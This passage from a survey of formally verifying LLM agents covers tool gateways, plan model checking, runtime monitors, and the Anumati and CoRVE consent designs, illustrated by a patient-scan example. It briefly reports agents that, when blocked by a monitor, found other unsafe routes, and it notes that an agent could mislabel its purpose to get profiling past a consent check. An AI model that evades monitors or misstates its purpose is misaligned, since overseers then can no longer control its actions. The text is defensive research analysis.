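| Internal activations | the activations contain a pattern that stands for sending | someone has to identify the pattern, and do so again whenever the model changes |

A queued tool call is the easiest to check, and it resembles what AJPF looks up in a BDI program. But it may not record the description the assistant used to choose the recipient. Once the assistant has turned "the trial coordinator" into Ben's address, the call is the same as if the assistant had looked up "the insurer's adviser". The plan text may preserve the difference, although it needs interpreting.

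Nowaczyk also suggests how such an agent could be committed to a plan. Once the agent adopts one, the surrounding program carries out the steps in order, checking each, until a trigger such as new evidence or a failed precondition prompts reconsideration. If a notice of withdrawal is also a trigger, this resembles open-minded commitment with the extra rule that Ada's case required. The commitment belongs to the whole system, and the program enforces it even if the model's next reply would have abandoned or ignored the plan.

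### Checking the program around the model

A designer can avoid asking what a language model intends by proving properties of the program that grants it access to tools. The proof treats the model as an oracle that might reply with anything. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) puts the model's replies in a single sequence with everything else the program can't predict, such as random numbers, timestamps and the decisions of human counsellors. A safety property that holds for every possible sequence holds however the model behaves. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), AgentVerify similarly checks temporal formulas on a finite-state model of the program that coordinates the agents, with the language model as a non-deterministic component.

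In Ada's case, a gateway could stand between the language model and the tool that sends scans, and pass on a request only if r = 1. The designer then models the language model as an agent that can request anything in any round. AG(send → r) is true, and unexpected output from the language model can't make premise 2 fail.

The gateway can fail if the assistant has another way to send the scan, such as an email tool that can attach it to a message. For this reason, Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool a narrow permission. The gateway also doesn't solve the problem of late notices. AG(send → c) is false for the same reason as before, and the designer still needs the lock or a rule about when withdrawal takes effect.

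*CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the language model's plan instead. The language model writes the plan as a Python program, which the system converts into a finite-state model. Before anything runs, the checker nuXmv tests this model against CTL formulas, and the system returns any counterexample to the language model to repair the plan. For Ada, the formula has to require the plan to check her consent immediately before sending, because a plan that checks on Monday and sends on Friday would satisfy a formula that only required an earlier check. Even with an immediate check, a notice withdrawing her consent may still be in transit.

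*CaMeLoT* also extracts the requirements from the user's prompt, so the formula itself may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in these agents. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The figure is for PDDL rather than CTL, so it only suggests what could go wrong. A mistranslated requirement is especially hard to notice because the checker will verify it just as it would the correct one.

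Other systems check each action just before the agent takes it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logic and prevents the model from generating actions that break them. In the paper's tests, agents using Agent-C always followed the rules and completed at least as many tasks as agents using rival safeguards.

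Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study. An assistant that can't send Ada's scan to the coordinator might copy it to a shared folder instead, so the rule should prohibit every route by which the scan could reach the coordinator.

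CaMeLoT, AgentVerify and Agent-C all use temporal requirements, not epistemic ones. Adding the knowledge operator K looks feasible if the agent is the gateway, whose local state may be only a few bits. A designer could describe the gateway in MCMAS and check AG(send → K_gateway c), with the language model again modelled as able to request anything. Testing for knowledge at run time would require the kind of monitor that *Runtime Verification* describes, which is practical for Ada's four states, but perfect recall makes it computationally demanding in larger systems.

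### Anumati's chain of consent records

Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, applies formal methods to consent between agents. When one agent calls another to do a task, current protocols establish whether it may make the call, but not on what terms. Anumati adds three kinds of record:

- A **policy document** lists the called agent's terms, clause by clause. Each version has a cryptographic hash, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.
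- A **consent record** states, for every clause, whether the calling agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The agent can accept the terms, reject them or accept only some. Each record points to the previous one, which forms a chain.
- An **adherence event** records the clause that the calling agent considered before a particular action, its decision and its reasons.

Kadaboina built a similar chain for human users of a consumer website. It proved which terms each user had accepted, but the median user spent under four seconds on the acceptance screen. Software agents can at least process every clause, so Anumati has them record an answer for each one.

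If the research team's agent asked the hospital's assistant for Ada's scan, the hospital's terms could forbid passing the scan to an insurer, and the agent would have to address that clause before each use. But the recorded consent would be the team's consent to those terms. Ada is not a party to that agreement, so the hospital would still need her consent to share the scan.

Kadaboina specified the life cycle of these records in TLA⁺ and checked nine properties, including that no call takes place without consent and that outdated consent eventually leads to a new record. All nine held, but the check allowed at most three policy versions, two versions of the calling agent's configuration and four adherence events.

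The property "no call without consent" is also weaker than its name suggests, because it requires only that some record in the chain accepts the terms, at least in part. The chain keeps old records forever, so one acceptance from last year satisfies the property even if the latest record is a rejection. The protocol requires the called agent to consult the active record, but this property doesn't test whether the agent does so.

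The other evidence is modest. The Python implementation has 35 unit tests, and its validation steps take microseconds. In a demonstration where one agent asked another to analyse customer data, the system blocked a request whose stated purpose was behavioural profiling and allowed one for statistical analysis. The calling agent declares its own purpose, so it could profile customers by labelling the request "statistical analysis". Kadaboina acknowledges that the model assumes good faith and that agents themselves report whether they understood a clause. The first deployments are meant to be within one organisation, where these assumptions are more reasonable.

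Anumati does address one way premise 2 can fail, in which the hospital replaces the agent after someone has checked it. Each consent record includes a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and settings, and any change requires new consent. But the agent supplies the fingerprint itself, and the other side can't verify it.

### CoRVE's consent tuple for robots

CoRVE is concerned with what happens to a person's consent when robots delegate tasks to one another. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, represents consent by six items:

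C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

H is the person, A the permitted types of action, S the permitted places or parts of the body, T the period of validity and E the exclusions. P is 1 if the robot may delegate to another and 0 (the default) if it may not.

The tuple is the first of three layers. The second records each delegation and how far it departs from the original consent. The third rates how irreversible each action is. A combined score then decides whether to ask the person again:

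Γ = α × irreversibility + β × time elapsed + γ × length of the chain + λ × ambiguity

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the worked example, a patient agrees to "daily care" from one robot, which delegates through a second to a third that is about to give oral medication. Multiplying each quantity by its weight gives four contributions to the score:

| Quantity | Value | Weight | Contribution |
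|---|---|---|---|
| irreversibility | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| time elapsed | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| length of the chain | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| ambiguity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The total, 0.495, exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the system asks the patient again. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215, so it can go ahead. The system asks before any irreversible action, such as a surgical incision, whatever the score.

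The decision about the medication depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Three of the maximum eight hours have passed; after one hour, the score would be 0.445, just under the threshold. But giving medication was never a permitted action, regardless of the time. A temporal formula based on the tuple would be stricter. It could require every action to be of a permitted type, in a permitted place, within the period and not excluded, and could forbid all delegation while P = 0. A model checker could check the robots' coordination program against this formula before anyone used it.

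Haklidir has not implemented CoRVE and describes its notation as conceptual scaffolding. The evaluation consists of three imagined scenarios and the calculation above. The weights and the threshold are illustrative.

Anumati and CoRVE leave out most of Singh's criteria for valid consent:

| Criterion | Anumati | CoRVE |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | a record of each decision | a tuple built from what the person says or does |
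| Free will and power | not covered | assumes free consent and cannot detect coercion |
| Truth and honesty | publishes the terms, but does not test whether they are accurate or complete | not covered |
| Cognition | the software agent reports that it understood | not covered |
| Capacity and attention | not covered for the people involved | not covered |
| Statutes | an extension for legal rules is under development | not covered |

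Neither system models withdrawal of consent either. Consent in Anumati becomes outdated if the terms, the agent's configuration or the person it acts for changes, but none of the seven states in its life cycle represents withdrawal. Haklidir says CoRVE doesn't model withdrawal yet, because a signal to stop would have to reach every robot in the chain in time. So neither design represents the run in which Ada withdraws while her notice is still in transit.
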